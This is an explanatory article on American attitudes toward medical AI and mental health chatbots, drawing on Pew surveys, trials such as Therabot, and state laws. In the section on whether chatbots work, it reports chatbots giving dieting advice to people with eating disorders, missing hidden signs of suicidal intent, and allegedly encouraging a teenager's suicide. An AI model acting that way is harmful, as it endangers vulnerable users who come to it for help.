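The steepest drop came when the doctor gave up the decision, as Tyson's explanation would predict. But part of that drop may have been disapproval of the doctor, since a physician who follows a chatbot completely sounds careless. The first drop is harder to explain as loss of control, because the doctor still made every decision. Some people seem to dislike any AI in their care, and human review wouldn't satisfy them. The researchers recruited participants through online notices and word of mouth, and most were women and most were university graduates, so the averages may not hold for China as a whole, let alone for the United States.

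Patients may also want control themselves, which a doctor's power to overrule the AI doesn't give them. In its 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Many use AI readily when the choice is theirs. In a 2026 poll, Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center found that adults were becoming less open to AI in their care, yet 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

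## Why did four in five people refuse a mental health chatbot?

Woebot and Wysa, which Pew Research Center gave as examples in its companion article, were among the best-known mental health chatbots in 2022. Both were phone apps built around cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse. If a user typed "I ruin everything I touch," Woebot might ask them to look for exaggeration in the thought and write a fairer version. Woebot used AI mainly to classify each message, then picked a reply its makers had written in advance. Wysa worked in much the same way and also sold sessions with human coaches.

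ChatGPT composes each reply word by word. It can discuss anything and follows a long conversation far better than the scripted apps did, but nobody checks a reply before the user reads it. Woebot's maker shut the app down in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization.

Few respondents were probably comparing these products, because most had never heard of a mental health chatbot and were judging Pew's description of one.

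### A chatbot in place of a person

Respondents read that people text the chatbot about their feelings or concerns and that it responds "without the involvement of a human." None of the other three descriptions ruled out human involvement so plainly. Even with the surgical robots, a patient could assume that a surgeon was in the room.

Pew also worded the chatbot question differently. For the other three uses, it asked about AI as part of a screening or operation that the person was already imagining. For chatbots, it asked whether people would want "to use" one if they were seeking mental health support, and many probably took this as a choice between a chatbot and a therapist. Both differences may have raised the number of refusals, though Pew didn't test other wordings.

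Pew then asked who should be able to use these chatbots. Forty-six percent said only people who are also seeing a human therapist, 23% said people with or without a therapist, and 28% said nobody. Most of those who refused a chatbot therefore didn't want to ban them. Even if everyone who favored a ban or skipped the question was among the 79% who refused, another 48% of respondents turned down a chatbot for themselves but would let some other people use one.

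Tyson and colleagues call these answers a further sign of caution. The answers also resemble people's wish for human review in other medical uses of AI, but the review would be weaker here. A dermatologist can examine every mole a program flags, while a therapist who sees someone once a week won't read everything a chatbot has told that person.

People who had heard of these chatbots were more tolerant of them: 34% would let anyone use them and 20% would ban them, compared with 18% and 32% of people who had heard nothing. But 71% of those who had heard of them still would not use one themselves. Only 19% called the chatbots a major advance, while 36% called them a minor one and 25% no advance at all. Among people familiar with AI skin cancer detection, 52% called that a major advance.

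### More support among people without a degree

Education had the opposite effect on answers about chatbots from its effect on the other three uses.

| Education | Would want skin cancer screening | Would want surgical robots | Would want pain programs | Would want chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 74% | 49% | 36% | 16% |
| College degree | 75% | 45% | 33% | 17% |
| Some college | 64% | 42% | 30% | 19% |
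| High school or less | 57% | 31% | 29% | 23% |

The 7-point gap on chatbots is small but probably not due to chance. Differences by race and ethnicity were wider, with 15% of White, 24% of Black and 31% of Hispanic adults willing to use one. Willingness also fell with age, from 26% of adults under 30 to 15% of those 65 and over. Men were slightly more willing than women (22% vs. 17%).

Cost and access to therapy could explain much of this. A therapist in private practice often charges well over $100 a session, and many don't take insurance. A college graduate with good coverage may see a chatbot as a poor substitute for a therapist, while someone who can't afford a therapist may compare it with no help at all. Access also differs by race. In a 2022 federal survey, about 56% of White adults with a mental illness had received treatment in the past year, compared with about 40% of Hispanic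 and 38% of Black adults.

Pew didn't ask about cost or access, or publish the chatbot answers by income, which would have been a more direct check. The patterns by race, age and education also overlap, because Hispanic and Black adults are younger on average than White adults and less likely to have a degree.

In June 2026 Pew asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that opinion again differed by race. On depression, 39% of White adults expected more harm and 14% more help, compared with 31% and 22% of Hispanic adults and 25% and 16% of Black adults. English-speaking Asian adults leaned slightly the other way, with 26% expecting more harm and 30% more help. Education and income made little or no difference. If that was also true in 2022, people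 without degrees were more willing to use a chatbot even though they didn't have a higher opinion of it, as one would expect if they had fewer alternatives.

### Did people fear losing human contact?

In 2022, 57% of people thought that using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment would worsen patients' personal relationships with their providers. Only 13% expected an improvement, and 29% expected little difference. People were more pessimistic about this than about the other four effects in Pew's question.

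This worry should matter more in mental health care than in skin cancer screening. A patient can dislike the dermatologist and still get a correct diagnosis, but in psychotherapy the relationship seems to be part of the treatment. A 2018 review of 295 studies found that patients with better working relationships with their therapists tended to improve more, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.28.

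The answers partly fit this explanation. Since 57% expected relationships to suffer and 65% wanted AI in their skin cancer screening, at least a fifth of people must have held both views. They apparently didn't mind AI where the relationship mattered less. But at least another fifth refused a chatbot without expecting AI to damage relationships between patients and providers. The relationship question was about medical AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

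By 2026 the share expecting worse relationships had fallen to 47%, and Yam and colleagues report that 10% expected better ones. There is no good evidence that the concern has eased, however, because people in 2026 could also answer that they were unsure, as they could on the general question about comfort. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* puts that group at between 22% and 32% on each of five questions about AI's effects. Among everyone else, between 60% and 69% expected worse relationships.

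Americans have similar worries about AI outside medicine. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, including 33% who expected it to weaken them a lot.

Experiments give more direct evidence that people value a human reply because it is human. In research published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and their colleagues showed people supportive messages written by an AI. They told some participants the truth and others that a person had written the messages. People rated the messages as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person was responding. Better writing alone wouldn't remove this objection to chatbots, because people want to know that somebody has listened.

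Privacy may be another reason, since a conversation about one's marriage or suicidal thoughts is more sensitive than a photograph of a mole. In 2022, 37% of people thought AI would make health records less secure. On a similar question in 2026, 51% expected worse privacy, even though many chose "not sure." According to PBS, about three-quarters of adults told KFF, a health policy research organization, that they were worried about the privacy of medical information people give to AI tools. Some people, however, find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing.

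### How many people use chatbots for support?

Pew asked about actual use in February 2026. The table compares those answers, from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, with the preferences people stated in 2022.

| Age | Would want a mental health chatbot, 2022 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 2026 | Use chatbots for medical advice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
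| 18-29 | 26% | 20% | 27% |
| 30-49 | 21% | 13% | 25% |
| 50-64 | 17% | 4% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 15% | 2% | 11% |

In every age group, fewer people used chatbots for emotional support in 2026 than had been willing to in 2022. Weighting the four groups by population gives a total of about 10% of adults, or more than 25 million people, who used them. That is consistent with a survey in which four in five refused.

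The comparison isn't exact, because Pew's 2022 question asked people to imagine they were seeking support, while the 2026 figures include everyone, many of whom didn't need it. Among young adults who did want support, the share using chatbots could be well above 20%. The products also differ. A person with ChatGPT already on their phone can ask for advice after a family argument without choosing a mental health app or thinking of it as mental health support. Someone who refused a chatbot in 2022 could have started doing this in 2025 without feeling that they had changed their mind.

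Figures for teenagers are similar to those for adults. Pew found that 12% of U.S. teens used chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). In a RAND-led survey of people aged 12 to 21, published in November 2025, about 13% had used generative AI for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, it was about 22%, close to Pew's figure for young adults.

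A December 2025 survey for George Mason University produced a far higher figure. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of adults used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so every day. "Manage stress" is broad enough that it could include asking for a meal plan in a busy week. Even so, only 49% of adults told Pew two months later that they used chatbots for any purpose. The George Mason survey had only 507 respondents and its sample probably included too many chatbot users, so Pew's numbers are more reliable.

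More people use chatbots for general health information, which shouldn't be counted as emotional support. In October 2025, 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. In June 2026, 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, often to understand symptoms or lab results. Pew Research Center (2026) also reports that 22% used them because they cost little or nothing and 18% to ask about health matters they were uncomfortable talking about. The last two reasons would apply at least as strongly to mental health.

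Greater use hasn't made people confident that chatbots help. In June 2026, 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. For stress, 29% saw more harm and 22% more help. For each problem, between 27% and 33% were unsure. Adults under 30 used chatbots the most and were also the most likely to see harm in using them for loneliness, at 49%. The young people who use chatbots may not be the ones who see harm in them, or some may keep using chatbots despite thinking they are bad for others, as many do with social media.

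People describe their own experience with chatbots in milder terms. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% of respondents said talking to chatbots hadn't changed how lonely they felt, 10% felt less lonely and 5% felt lonelier. The other 40% had never talked to one.

### Do the chatbots work?

In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published the first randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. They had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on therapy conversations that their team wrote. The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 could use Therabot whenever they liked, while the other 104 waited for access.

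Among depressed participants, depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27 fell by an average of 6.1 points for those given Therabot and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with the chatbot. Participants used it for about six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. The Rubin experiments seem to conflict with these results, but people who agree to try an AI therapist probably mind the absence of a human less than most people do.

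The result is promising, with some limits. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so almost any treatment looks good by comparison, and the trial can't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. It also didn't test a chatbot without human involvement. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

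A 2025 British study came closer to the arrangement that 46% of Pew's respondents would allow. It followed 244 patients in group therapy. Between sessions, 150 of them used an AI support app and 94 used ordinary workbooks. The app users attended more sessions and were more likely to recover. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the app users may have been more motivated to begin with.

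Most people who seek support from AI use general chatbots, which neither study tested. MIT and OpenAI researchers ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the style and topic of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

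Some failures have been much more serious. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. Stanford researchers reported in 2025 that several therapy chatbots missed signs of suicidal intent hidden in a factual question and simply answered it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

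These cases show that chatbots can fail people in danger, but not how often they fail or how many people they help. The cases came to light after Pew's 2022 survey, so they can't explain its results, though they may have contributed to the pessimism of 2026.

### State laws and the limits people wanted

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they can't let it conduct therapy. For products sold as therapy, the law is closer to the ban that 28% of respondents favored than to the more popular option of limiting chatbots to people who also see a therapist. Nevada also prohibited companies from presenting AI as a provider of mental health care.

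Utah took a more permissive approach, close to what 23% of respondents wanted. Anyone may use a mental health chatbot there, but the company must disclose that the chatbot is AI and can't sell users' personal health information. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

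None of these four laws requires chatbot users to be seeing a therapist, although that was the most popular limit in Pew's survey. Such a requirement would be hard to enforce, since a company would have to check whether each user had a therapist, and it would exclude the people who turn to chatbots because they can't get one. Illinois's law allows general chatbots as long as their makers don't offer them as therapy, so a resident can still ask ChatGPT for emotional support.

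Prescriptions are one way to keep a clinician involved. In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults who are taking medication for depression and are under a clinician's care. It provides set exercises and short lessons rather than a chatbot.
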